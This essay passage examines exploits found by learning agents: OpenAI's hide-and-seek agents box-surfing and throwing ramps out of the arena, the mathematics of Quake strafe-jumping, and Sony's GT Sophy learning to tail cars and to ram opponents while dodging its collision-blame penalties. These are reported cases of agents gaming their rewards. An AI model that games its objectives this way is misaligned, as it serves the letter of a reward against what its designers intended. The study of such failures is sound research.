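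The movement rule effectively pushes an agent whenever it chooses to move, whether or not it is standing on the floor. Requiring the agent to be on the floor would leave it stuck on ramps unless the condition included them, and an agent on top of a box would still be unable to walk across it. A more realistic fix would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on, so that it could walk across a box but not drive it. OpenAI could also have left the movement rule alone and stopped agents from grabbing the object beneath them. Baker and colleagues do not report trying any of these fixes.

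"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" presents surfing in its results as the fifth stage of an impressive progression, and in its discussion as the first example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Both descriptions are fair, but surfing is poor support for one of the paper's larger claims, that competition can produce skills grounded in physics. It works only because the simulation leaves out a basic law of motion, whereas building a fort or climbing a ramp would also work in a real room.

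### Other physics exploits

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often found unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine. The technology site Packt Hub listed three examples besides surfing. There is less evidence for these than for surfing, because the published accounts describe each in about a sentence and do not report how much it helped the team that used it.

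In the first version of the arena, nothing discouraged agents from leaving. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues add that the hiders shielded themselves with the boxes as they ran. This was a good way to earn the reward because seekers could not see through the boxes and the hiders had a 96-step head start.

Hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles, according to Thor Benson (2019) in the news site Inverse and Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*. Neither article explains how a ramp could pass through a wall. Physics engines often let two objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so a wedge-shaped ramp forced into a wall at an awkward angle might come out on the far side. This was better for the hiders than locking the ramps, because seekers could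 still climb a locked ramp, which they needed to do to surf.

Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Some of the launch is ordinary physics, since a ramp turns forward speed into upward speed. But the agents could also keep pushing themselves in the air, and the physics engine may have added more speed at the wall when it separated the colliding objects. The published descriptions are too short to tell how much each effect contributed.

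### A penalty for leaving and a defence against surfing

OpenAI discouraged hiders from running away by changing the reward. An agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. Escaping gains a hider at most 2 points per step, because it turns a −1 into a +1. If the 10 points were subtracted only once, a hider could recover them in five steps. If they are subtracted at every step, in the same way that the other rewards are applied, a hidden runaway gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step, much worse than the −1 for being seen. Such a penalty discourages agents from leaving but, unlike a change to the rules, doesn't make it impossible.

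In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, agents also lost reward if they took an object out of the arena, which would discourage hiders from throwing out the ramps. Baker and colleagues do not mention such a penalty for the main game, or any fix for the upward launch.

Another of their experiments shows that agents can get around a penalty on where they stand. In this game the seekers tried to collect food pellets and the hiders tried to stop them, and a small penalty kept the hiders away from the outer walls once the preparation phase was over. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The seekers could not act during that phase, but the hiders could still move them. When the researchers applied the wall penalty throughout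 the episode, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner, though learning this took twice as much training. The penalty was not meant to prevent trapping, so this is not a failed fix.

Box surfing stayed in the game, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box they could before building their fort. This took about 78 million episodes, compared with 10 million for the defence against ramps. The difference is not surprising, because there are only two ramps but up to nine boxes.

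The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time. In an arena with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has 96 steps to secure 11 objects, or fewer than nine steps for each, including the time to reach it. The hider also needs a fort. Teams of two locked only 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three only 36 percent more.

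Another of the paper's results fits this explanation less well. When the researchers put more boxes in the arena than the agents had met in training, the hiders' reward declined only slowly. If time was the problem, it should have fallen sharply. Perhaps a surfer needs only one free box near a ramp, so once the hiders have missed one, further boxes make little difference. In that case, securing most of the boxes would protect the hiders much less than securing all of them.

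Self-play therefore produced a counter to the exploit but did not neutralise it. The hiders also had to spend much of their preparation time locking boxes, which a correct movement rule would have made unnecessary. This hardly matters in a research environment, and OpenAI was pleased to see another round of adaptation. In a game for people, every hider would have to do this chore at the start of every match.

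### Measuring how boxes move

During training, Baker and colleagues recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved, and how many of each were locked at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the episode. Most stages of learning clearly changed these statistics. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose in the main part of the game. Hiders also locked more boxes during preparation once they learned to defend against surfing.

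Surfing itself only slightly increased box movement. The statistic is the same whether a seeker drags a box along the floor or rides on it. Someone with only the graphs would probably have noticed the hiders' reaction before the exploit, and would then have had to work out why the hiders were suddenly locking everything. Ubisoft's counts of player actions had a similar weakness because they combined dodges that avoided a tackle with dodges that reversed direction.

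A better statistic for this exploit would count the steps in which an agent speeds up while standing on an unlocked object. A simulator can easily compute this, but a designer who thought of it in advance would probably have fixed the movement rule too.

Baker and colleagues are themselves sceptical of such measures. They point out that the total distance an object moves does not reveal its direction, and that good statistics will become difficult and expensive to design as environments grow. Reward does not reliably show progress either when two teams learn together, because it can stay level whether both are improving or neither is. Ratings like chess players' Elo scores can show agents getting stronger, but not whether they have learned a new skill or improved an old one. Watching the agents play worked in this case, but the researchers expect it to become impractical in larger environments.

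Their alternative was a set of five separate tests. One was to find a box, lock it and return to the starting point. The tests measure general abilities and would have been little use for finding exploits. Agents from later stages did better at navigation and memory, but the stage made little difference on the building tasks, where agents that had never used a tool did about as well as agents that could surf.

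### Later versions of the game

Several groups have rebuilt or rerun hide-and-seek since 2019, but none of the projects below reports box surfing. *SRL* (2023), a paper on a system for large-scale training, comes closest to a replication. It used the same environment settings, network and training parameters as OpenAI and reached ramp defence up to five times faster. However, its experiments end at ramp defence, which it treats as the final stage. On a map twice the size, it measured progress by the number of locked ramps, which would not show whether agents surfed.

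*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used the simpler version with one corner room. Its method started many episodes from situations in which the agents still had much to learn, and it produced all four stages of that version with half the data that ordinary self-play needed. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), Kamal, Niazi and Afzal reproduced chasing and fort building with agents that could fly. They left out the ramps because flying agents don't need them. These agents don't need to surf either, because they can already move without touching the ground.

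Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. OpenAI's run took five days with about 4,000 games in parallel, according to Benson. Shacklett and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run on a graphics processor at 1.9 million steps per second. They estimate that a single consumer card could complete all the stages in about a day and a half, but they did not do the run. Their version has its own physics code, so surfing would appear only if the new movement rule had the same gap as the old one.

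OpenAI published the code for the environment, but *SRL* notes that its training system is not open source. In May 2024, a user of OpenAI's public code repository asked whether anyone could reproduce the training. The evidence for box surfing therefore still comes from OpenAI's own runs. That evidence is good because it includes videos, a clear mechanism and examples of surfing in several versions of the game, but nobody has independently checked the timing of 380 million episodes.

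The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), replaces this kind of training with a pretrained AI model that sees the arena through generated images, moves by writing short programs and keeps notes for later games. One hider arranges the scene, and one seeker then searches it. With five games to a round, hiders were building shelters by the fourth round and seekers were climbing ramps by the tenth. *AgentGarten* cautions against using these results to compare learning speed directly, because the model already knew what ramps and walls are for. That knowledge might also make it slower to find an exploit like surfing, since it has no reason to expect a box to carry its rider across the floor.

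## Quake: gaining speed by jumping and turning

OpenAI's box-riding came from a movement rule that worked well on the floor but badly on top of a box. Quake, a series of first-person shooters by id Software, has had a similar flaw in its movement code since 1996. The code is supposed to limit how fast players can run, but a player who keeps jumping and turns at the right rate can go much faster. Players call this *strafe jumping* or bunny-hopping (to strafe is to move sideways). id later published the code, so anyone can calculate how the trick works. People discovered it in the 1990s, long before the programmer Matthew Earl trained an agent to do it.

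### The acceleration rule

In Quake III Arena (1999), the game combines the keys a player presses with the direction they face to get a *wish direction* $\hat w$, an arrow of length 1. The *wish speed* $s$ is how fast the player wants to go, normally 320 game units per second. Debian's *bg_pmove.c*, a copy of the movement code from a version that volunteers maintain, contains the rule that changes the player's velocity $v$ at each update:

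$$c = v\cdot\hat w, \qquad p = \min(a\,s\,\Delta t,\; s - c), \qquad v \leftarrow v + p\,\hat w$$

Here $a$ is an acceleration setting, $\Delta t$ is the length of the update, $p$ is the size of the push, and $c$ is the component of the velocity in the wish direction. If $c$ has reached $s$, the code adds nothing.

When a player runs straight ahead, $c$ equals their speed, so the pushes stop at 320. But if the wish direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of travel, then $c = |v|\cos\theta$, which is less than the player's speed. The code compares this smaller number with the limit, so it can still push a player who is already moving at 320. The push is partly sideways and partly forwards, so it both turns the player and speeds them up.

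In the air, $a$ is 1. With an update of 0.008 seconds, the largest possible push is $P = 1 \times 320 \times 0.008 = 2.56$. To find the best angle, consider small and large angles separately. At small angles the limit cuts the push short, so $p = s - c$ and the new speed satisfies

$$|v'|^2 = |v|^2 + s^2 - c^2$$

Widening the angle makes $c$ smaller and the new speed higher. Once the angle is wide enough for a full push, the formula becomes

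$$|v'|^2 = |v|^2 + 2Pc + P^2$$

and widening the angle further lowers the new speed. The best angle is therefore the smallest one that allows a full push, where $c = s - P = 317.44$.

At a speed of 320, this means $\cos\theta = 317.44/320$, so the best angle is about 7 degrees, and one update raises the speed to about 322.5. At 500, well above the supposed limit, the best angle is about 51 degrees, and one update raises the speed to about 501.6. Holding the forward and right keys sets the wish direction 45 degrees to the right of where the player is looking, so at 500 the player needs to look only about 6 degrees to the right of where they are going.

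At the best angle, every update adds the same amount, $P(2s - P) \approx 1632$, to the square of the speed. The rule sets no maximum speed, but speed rises more slowly as the player gets faster. A player starting at 320 and keeping the best angle would reach about 553 after one second in the air and 714 after two. *What is Strafe Jumping?*, a study of the trick and its history by Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin, puts the practical gain at up to double the normal speed.

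A player doesn't need to hit the angle exactly, as long as any error is on the wide side. At a speed of 500, any angle below about 50.2 degrees gives no push, since $c$ is above 320. At 60 degrees, almost 10 degrees too wide, the player still gains about 1.3 units per update of a possible 1.6.

### Avoiding friction

On the ground, friction removes 4.8 percent of a running player's speed at each 0.008-second update. At a speed of 500, this is a loss of 24 units, roughly what 15 perfect updates in the air would add. A player who lands at 500 and runs straight ahead slows back to 320 in about 0.07 seconds.

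Quake III lets a player avoid this loss because its code checks for a jump before it applies friction. If the player presses jump in time for the first ground update, the code treats them as airborne again and skips ground friction. The player has to release the key and press it again for each jump, so the technique requires good timing as well as the right angle.

Jumping only preserves speed. The extra speed comes from the acceleration rule, which has the same gap on the ground. There, $a$ is 10, so the largest push is 25.6, and a player who keeps to the best angle can reach about 410 before friction cancels the gain. This helps explain why experienced players begin with a sharp turn on the ground, called a circle jump or pre-strafe. *The code behind Quake's movement tricks explained*, by Matt's Ramblings, describes this move for the first Quake.

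In their introduction, Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin trace the bug to the calculation of ground friction, but when they later examine the code, they identify the acceleration function as the main cause. The arithmetic supports the second explanation. The acceleration function produces the extra speed, and friction only determines how much of it the player keeps.

### The fix that id switched off

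The file also contains a rule that would prevent strafe jumping. It treats the wish direction and wish speed together as a target velocity, $s\hat w$, and moves the player's velocity straight towards it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \min\left(P,\; |s\hat w - v|\right)\,\frac{s\hat w - v}{|s\hat w - v|}$$

The new velocity lies on the line between the old velocity and the target. It can be written as $(1-\lambda)v + \lambda s\hat w$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so

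$$|v'| \le (1-\lambda)|v| + \lambda s \le \max(|v|, s)$$

Under this rule, a player below the speed limit can't exceed it by turning, and a player already above it, perhaps after an explosion, can't gain more speed. For a player moving at 500 with a wish direction 51 degrees to the side, this rule lowers the speed to about 498.0, while the rule in use raises it to 501.6.

Changing a single 1 to a 0 in the code would switch from one rule to the other. id explained in a code comment why it did not make the change: "proper way (avoids strafe jump maxspeed bug), but feels bad".

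John Carmack, id's lead programmer, gave a fuller explanation in his public work diary, *plan 1999* (Carmack, 1999), while the game was still in testing. He called strafe jumping "an exploitable bug" and argued that the effort people had put into learning it did not justify keeping it. He wanted characters to look like action heroes, and he didn't think action heroes would hop down a hallway like rabbits. He also preferred playing against people who ran and dodged. But when he changed the code to prevent the trick, he found that the change also made ordinary running worse.

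Carmack did not describe the change, but the two rules handle sharp turns differently. Suppose a player running at 320 suddenly tries to move directly sideways, with the normal ground friction and acceleration. Under the rule in use, their speed drops to about 274 during the turn and then recovers. Under the alternative, it drops to about 177, because part of each push goes into cancelling the old forward motion, which friction is already slowing down. Movement would probably feel sluggish to a player who constantly changes direction in a fight, and this may be what he disliked.

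He also tried a simpler fix, which made players wait at least 250 milliseconds after landing before they could jump again. This left the acceleration rule unchanged and gave friction time to slow them down. A player running straight slows from 500 to 320 in about 70 milliseconds, so the wait would have removed the extra speed before the next jump. Even a player who turned perfectly on the ground would have slowed towards 410.

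Players sent Carmack what he called hate mail, but some reasonable messages persuaded him that "a single immediate jump after landing may be important to gameplay", and he promised to experiment. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News* reports that he reversed the delay within hours because of its side effects. His diary only partly supports this. In it, he attributes the unwanted change in running to his attempt to fix the code, and his doubts about the delay to the messages.

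The published code still contains part of the delay. After a hard landing, it starts a 250-millisecond timer, with a comment about not allowing another jump for a little while. But the function that handles jumping never checks the timer, so players can jump again immediately.

Strafe jumping therefore survived for two reasons. Carmack kept the acceleration rule because the alternative made running worse, and he seems to have given up the delay because players objected. With the delay, players could still have gained some speed by turning, but they could not have built it up from jump to jump. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin give most of the credit to the players, but the diary and the comment suggest that the feel of ordinary running mattered about as much.

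### From bug to feature

Players and developers already disagreed about speed tricks in Doom, id's earlier shooter. A player who ran forwards and sideways at once moved about 41 percent faster than normal, enough to cross a square diagonally in the time it took to run along one side. Bailey (1997), in *Zigzagging Through A Strange Universe*, writes that players who raced through the game loved this, partly because it was awkward and rewarded practice, but that id considered it a bug and kept it out of Quake. Quake III's movement code scales diagonal input to prevent this kind of distortion, but it still lets players gain speed by jumping and turning.

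Anthony Bailey belonged to Quake done Quick, a group that tried to finish Quake as fast as possible. He studied the game's physics by running with the engine's measurements displayed on the screen. His article explains two ways to exceed the speed limit of 320. Tapping the left and right keys alternately while running could raise the speed to 410, and alternating left and right jumps could raise it to about 380. At least two other players had found the first technique independently. Bailey wondered whether these techniques would become unintentional features, as diagonal running had in Doom.

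Players resisted changes to movement even before Quake III. In 1998, an id programmer nicknamed Zoid rewrote Quake II's movement code to give players more control in the air. According to Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin, players complained, and Carmack conceded that subtle changes to physics can have many unintended effects. A day later, id let each server choose whether to use the new movement.

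id's level designers then began to build on the trick. On the Quake III map Q3DM6, a strafe jump from a bridge takes a player to the railgun, a powerful weapon, in just under 3 seconds. Without the jump, the trip takes 10 to 15 seconds. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin conclude that id clearly designed the map with this jump in mind. Removing strafe jumping after that would have meant changing the map as well as the movement code.

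Players also made DeFrag, a modified version of Quake III in which they race through obstacle courses. Some used it to practise, and others filmed elaborate group stunts. Quake Live, id's later browser version of Quake III, included official lessons in strafe jumping. It eventually let beginners hop forwards automatically by holding two keys, which Rock Paper Shotgun describes as faster than running but slower than a proper strafe jump.

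The rule spread to other games. DragonFly BSD's *Physics Player*, a copy of code from Doom 3 (2004), contains the same acceleration rule and the same disabled alternative, with the same comment that the alternative feels bad. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin found nearly identical code in Return to Castle Wolfenstein, which another studio built on id's technology.

Developers have treated similar tricks in different ways:

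| Technique | Game | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Running diagonally for extra speed | Doom | id left it out of Quake |
| Using a rocket's explosion to jump higher | Quake | id kept it |
| Strafe jumping | Quake III | id tried to remove it, then designed a map around it |
| "Skiing" down slopes to build up speed | Tribes | Official, documented feature from Tribes 2 onwards |
| Bunny-hopping | Counter-Strike | Valve tried to stop it |

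id deliberately made explosions push players, but says it did not foresee that players would use the push for rocket-jumping. In strafe jumping, even the underlying effect was unintended. Both became accepted techniques, so a trick's origin doesn't determine whether a studio should keep it.

The effect on other players seems more relevant. Strafe jumping makes the whole match faster, and anyone can learn it, though Bailey also noted that players have less immediate control in mid-air. By contrast, Ubisoft objected to wall-stalling in Roller Champions because one skilled player kept the ball while five others had nothing to do. Strafe jumping did create a wide gap between experts and beginners, which is presumably why Quake Live added lessons and an easier version.

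### Why the first Quake demands more precision

Earl's agent learned the movement of the first Quake, which uses a similar rule but a much lower limit in the air. QuakeWorld.nu's *QW physics air* gives the numbers for QuakeWorld, the version for online play. The code compares $c$ with 30 but still calculates the maximum push from the full wish speed of 320. With an acceleration setting of 10 and an update of 0.014 seconds, that maximum is $10 \times 320 \times 0.014 = 44.8$. The push is the smaller of 44.8 and $30 - c$.

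Since the maximum push is now larger than the limit, the best angle no longer depends on the player's speed. For a shortened push, $|v'|^2 = |v|^2 + 30^2 - c^2$, which is highest when $c = 0$, at exactly 90 degrees. One update at that angle raises a player's speed from 320 to about 321.4, or from 500 to about 500.9.

The limit of 30 was presumably meant to give players little control over their speed in the air. It stops them from gaining speed at moderate angles, but the trick still works in a narrow range around 90 degrees. The table compares the two games, using updates of 0.008 seconds for Quake III and 0.014 for QuakeWorld.

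| Speed | Quake III: best angle | Quake III: angles that add speed | QuakeWorld: best angle | QuakeWorld: angles that add speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 320 | 7° | 0–90° | 90° | 85–94° |
| 500 | 51° | 50–90° | 90° | 87–93° |
| 700 | 63° | 63–90° | 90° | 88–92° |

The best angle in QuakeWorld also makes it hard to travel in a straight line. At a speed of 320, a full sideways push of 30 turns the player's path by about 5 degrees per update. The game updates about 71 times per second, so a player who always pushed to the same side would turn a full circle in about a second. In Quake III, the best angle turns the path by only about 7 degrees per second at a speed of 320 and 28 degrees per second at 500.

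A human player can turn more slowly by accepting smaller pushes. If $c$ is 25, the push is 5 and the path turns by about 64 degrees per second, but the square of the speed rises by 275 per update instead of a possible 900. A computer can take the full push and switch sides at every update, so the turns cancel. Matt's Ramblings, Earl's video channel, describes scripted runs that do this with joystick-like inputs. The script picks the best angle on every frame, so the player travels almost straight. One run completed the game in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, more than two minutes faster than the human record.

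The first Quake also applies ground physics for one frame between jumps, even if the player's timing is perfect. Because the best angle is smaller on the ground, the best human players tap the forward key just before landing. To match them, an agent has to learn this adjustment as well as the turning.

### Earl's agent

Earl wrote a copy of Quake's player movement in Python and trained an agent in it with PPO, the algorithm that Ubisoft and OpenAI had used. Earl reports in *Quake 1 Movement Physics Reinforcement Learning* that training took about 150 million steps, or roughly a day on one desktop processor. If each step was one update of 0.014 seconds, the agent practised for about 24 days of continuous game time. It then beat the human record on a practice map called 100m.

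The Python version could have contained errors that the agent exploited, so a record set only there would mean little. Earl therefore ran the trained policy in Quake itself, on a modified game server. A program read the player's state from the server, passed it to the policy and sent back the movement commands. This produced an ordinary Quake recording that anyone with the full game could replay.

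Recordings made this way had their clock shifted by about 0.15 seconds compared with human ones, enough to matter in a short race. On the 100m map, the player appears slightly above the floor and falls, and nobody can control the height of that fall. Earl corrected the timing by lining up the two falls before comparing the runs.

The comparison still favours the agent because the modified server paused after each frame until the next command arrived, so the agent always had time to calculate its move. A human has to react while the game keeps running. Earl doesn't say in his summary whether he limited how quickly the agent could switch keys, so some of its advantage may have come from inputs that no person could produce.

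The summary also reports a total reward of about 5,700 without giving its formula. It doesn't list which parts of the technique Earl built in by hand, or say whether the agent had to learn when to press jump. His name for the main measure of progress, "zero_start_total_reward_mean", suggests that only some training runs began from a standstill. If the others began with the player already moving fast, the agent would have practiced at high speed before it could reach those speeds itself. That would be a sensible way to speed up training, but it would also make the trick easier to find.

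Even an agent with no such help would not have discovered anything new about the game. Earl set out to teach a computer to strafe jump, and players had known about bunny-hopping since at least 1997. The agent contributed precision, refining a known trick until it could beat the best human time on that map. OpenAI's seekers, by contrast, found box-riding when nobody was looking for it. Quake's players had years of play before any agent did, and a strong reason to look for extra speed.

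The agent is also less surprising because an exact formula gives the best angle for a single update, and a script can apply it without any training. Learning is more useful for what the formula leaves out, such as how to build up speed on the ground, when to change sides and how to stay on course. Comparing the agent with a good script on the same map would show how much it had learned about these skills, but Earl compared it only with the human record.

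In *BunnyRL*, a more recent project, an agent learned to bunny-hop under rules like those of Valve's Source engine, which contains some early Quake code. The simulator and the training together ran at about 1.84 million steps per second, roughly a thousand times as fast as Earl's. The agent first finished the course after 1.6 billion steps, which took 13 minutes, and finished consistently after 3.1 billion, or 25 minutes. It needed about ten times as many steps as Earl's agent took in total, although the courses and rules were different.

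*BunnyRL* describes a reward for moving forward and keeping up speed. Later versions added a bonus for skipping unnecessary platforms and penalties for stalling or deliberately dying, because the developers wanted a fast route rather than safe, slow hopping. They had also designed the course so that a player could not cross the final gap by walking. The reward and the course therefore both encouraged the agent to learn a trick that its developers already knew. To test whether an agent would discover strafe jumping unprompted, a researcher would have to reward it only for finishing, on a course that it could also complete by ordinary running.

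## Gran Turismo: following faster cars and finding gaps in the collision rules

Gran Turismo, Sony's racing series for the PlayStation, has realistic physics, and most of the surprises there came from the reward rather than from a fault in the movement code, as strafe jumping did in Quake. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony's research company, Sony AI, trained to beat the world's best players. The agent also had to race fairly, and motor sport leaves its rules on fair racing to the judgement of referees called stewards. When the team tried to turn those rules into numbers, its agents learned to hit other cars without being penalised.

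### Ten decisions a second

GT Sophy raced in Gran Turismo Sport on the PlayStation 4. It received the shape of the track for about the next six seconds of travel, the position and motion of nearby cars, and details such as the load on each tyre. The game updates its physics 60 times a second, and GT Sophy chose how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer on every sixth update, or ten times a second. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above 10.

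The agent reacted in about 25 milliseconds, while professional athletes need 200 to 250. The team retrained it with artificial delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times on the Lago Maggiore track. Its speed there therefore did not depend on reacting faster than humans.

Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so for solo driving Sony AI trained its agent on ten consoles with 20 cars on each. The agent could get around a track within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95 percent of the human players in a reference set. It then trained for at least nine more days to take the last tenths of a second off its lap times. In total it drove for more than 45,000 hours.

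### The reward, term by term

The reward was a weighted sum of terms, and the team tuned the weights by hand. Three terms differed at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the game's version of the Le Mans course, where cars exceed 300 km/h.

| Term | What it measured | Shortcut it was meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; nothing while off course | None; this was the main reward for speed |
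| Off-course penalty | Time off course × speed squared (× speed at Sarthe) | Cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Scraping along walls instead of braking |
| Tyre-slip penalty (not at Sarthe) | Amount and angle of slip at each tyre | None; it helped the agent learn to control the car |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on nearby cars, minus metres lost | Following a car without trying to pass |
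| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for contact with another car | Pushing cars aside |
| Rear-end penalty | Square of the speed difference when hitting a car in front | Bumping a car from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty (only at Sarthe) | A further fixed amount for contact that was probably the agent's fault | Sideswiping on straights and causing collisions in curves |

The off-course penalty takes speed into account because a fast car spends less time on a shortcut than a slow one, so a penalty based on time alone would be smaller for cutting a corner at high speed. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so at Sarthe the penalty was in effect proportional to the distance the agent drove off the track. On the other two tracks, the penalty per metre also increased with speed.

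The agent could also have earned the passing bonus by cutting a corner to pass another car. Wurman and colleagues therefore counted the bonus only if the agent was on the course before or after the step. They switched it off in Sarthe's first and last chicanes (tight left-right bends), where corners were easy to cut.

Researchers tested the off-course penalty by removing it from the solo agent at Lago Maggiore and training with five seeds. With the penalty, the average lap took 114.47 seconds and 98 percent of laps stayed within the limits. Without it, the average rose to 115.07 seconds and only 90 percent did. One likely reason the agent became slower, despite being freer to cut corners, is that it still received no reward for progress off the course, so leaving the track still had a drawback. The agent may also have lost grip on the grass. The result might have been different at Sarthe,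 the track that Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) uses to illustrate how an agent can learn to cut corners when it isn't penalised for doing so.

Fuchs, Song and colleagues had found earlier, in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that agents with no penalty for hitting walls did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. A fixed penalty also failed, because agents either ignored it or stopped the car completely to avoid any risk of contact, depending on the penalty's size. A penalty that grew with the square of the speed solved the problem, because it was small for a light touch and large for a fast impact.

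It is less clear whether grinding along the wall was fast. Fuchs, Song and colleagues blame the discount on later rewards, which makes an agent less likely to give up speed now for a better exit from the curve. That would mean grinding lost time overall. But *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes the wall penalty as a way to stop agents from using walls to change direction quickly. If hitting a wall does save time, the game's physics is flawed because it slows cars too little on contact. Comparing lap times with and without wall contact would settle the question.

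### Following a fast car

The progress reward was based on metres covered, with no bonus for finishing first. It was enough to make the agent fast when it drove alone. In traffic, the agent learned an unintended strategy of following the car ahead if that car was fast enough, because this earned nearly as much reward as passing and avoided the risk of a crash.

A simplified example shows how little the agent gained by passing. Suppose both cars travel at 60 metres per second, and a successful pass takes the agent from 10 metres behind its opponent to 5 metres ahead. This earns 15 metres of extra progress. If a failed attempt stops the car for five seconds, it costs about 235 metres after discounting (GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per decision). With $p$ for the chance of a crash, passing is worthwhile only if

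$$15(1-p) > 235p$$

so $p$ must be below 6 percent. Following is the better choice for any agent that crashes more often than that.

Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on other cars. Let $d_i$ be the distance along the track from the agent to opponent $i$, positive if the opponent is ahead. At each decision, the agent received

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i')$$

where $d_i'$ is the new distance and the sum includes only cars up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. The agent earned the bonus gradually as it closed in, pulled level and moved away. The bonus was also symmetric, so an opponent that gained ground cost the agent an equal amount.

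Without this symmetry, the agent could have passed a car, dropped back and passed it again for another reward, much as OpenAI's boat kept returning to the same three targets. The symmetry makes dropping back cancel the gain from passing. It also encourages defending, since the agent loses reward when another car passes it.

The bonus resembles the potential-based rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but there is a small difference. Write $\Phi$ for the agent's lead over a nearby car in metres, which is negative when the agent is behind, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. Then

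$$\Phi' - \Phi = (\gamma\Phi' - \Phi) + (1-\gamma)\Phi'$$

The first bracket on the right is potential-based, so it does not change which policy is best. The last term gives the agent a reward of about 1 percent of its lead at every decision and a penalty when it is behind. The bonus therefore makes it better to be in front, as the team wanted.

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained a later agent to drive from camera images, using a similar reward that gave passing three times the weight of progress. With that weighting, a successful pass in the example above would be worth 60. A crash would also lose the agent up to 90 in passing bonus as the opponent drove out of range, but the acceptable chance of a crash would still rise from 6 to about 16 percent.

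Wurman and colleagues measured the effect of the passing bonus in an ablation at Sarthe. Four copies of each agent raced four copies of a slightly weaker GT Sophy for points, and a score of 19.5 meant a tie. The full agent scored 19.73, and the agent without the passing bonus scored 14.88, the largest drop from any change in that comparison.

GT Sophy did not learn from the bonus when to pass. It took the first opportunity on a straight, even when this left its opponent enough room to pass it back. The discount on later rewards may have encouraged this. If the agent gains 15 metres and loses them ten seconds later, the loss counts as only about 5 metres, so the early pass still earns a net bonus.

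### Slipstreaming

A car pushes air out of the way, so another car close behind it meets less resistance. Racing drivers call this slipstreaming or drafting. The driver behind can build up speed, then pull out and pass, a move known as a slingshot. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) traces it to Junior Johnson, who won the 1960 Daytona 500 in an underpowered car after discovering the effect during practice.

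The power needed to push through air grows with the cube of speed. If a car has a top speed of 300 km/h and the slipstream cuts its air resistance by a fifth (an invented figure), its new top speed is about

$$300 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right)^{1/3} \approx 323 \text{ km/h}$$

Ubisoft's agents probably overused the Draft, a similar bonus in Roller Champions. In Gran Turismo, however, players are supposed to learn slipstreaming, and Sony AI had trouble getting its agent to practise it enough. A slingshot requires a long straight with an opponent at the right distance, and that may happen only a few times in a race or not at all. Wurman and colleagues call this the *exposure problem*. An agent can't learn from situations it hardly ever meets, and in a race those situations depend partly on the opponents' behaviour. If every opponent in training keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass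 only on the left.

The team asked a retired Gran Turismo competitor to identify the important situations on each track, then started many training episodes in them. To learn slipstreaming, the agent started behind a single car on a straight. Simple steering programs kept some of these cars on a chosen side of the track so that the agent would practise passing on both sides. The team mixed these episodes with ordinary driving throughout training.

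Even then, the agent repeatedly gained and lost the skill during training, because it learned from random samples of stored experience, and a sample with few slipstream situations could make it worse at them. Sony AI therefore stored each kind of situation separately and drew a fixed share of every sample from each. In the comparison at Sarthe, removing the slipstream episodes lowered the score from 19.73 to 18.57, and also storing all the experience together lowered it further, to 16.73.

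### From avoiding contact to ramming

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team developed the collision penalties. The agent could detect that it had touched another car but not who was to blame. In early tests, Sony AI penalised it for every contact. Against skilled drivers from Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, these agents were sometimes too timid, braking near other cars or giving way as an opponent approached. This was a sensible response to the reward, because an agent was penalised even when another car drove into it.

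Sony AI trained an agent with very large collision penalties to demonstrate their effect. The agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for all the other cars to pass, and then drove around the track alone.

The team then tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. It considered training a separate program to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so it wrote rules by hand, based on those examples and conversations with stewards. It tried several versions, and the agents found ways to hit opponents without a penalty in all of them. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive.

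Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, Polyphony Digital's drivers tested the latest agents. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and aggressively blocked anyone who tried to pass. The testers told Sony AI that stewards would throw these agents out of a real event.

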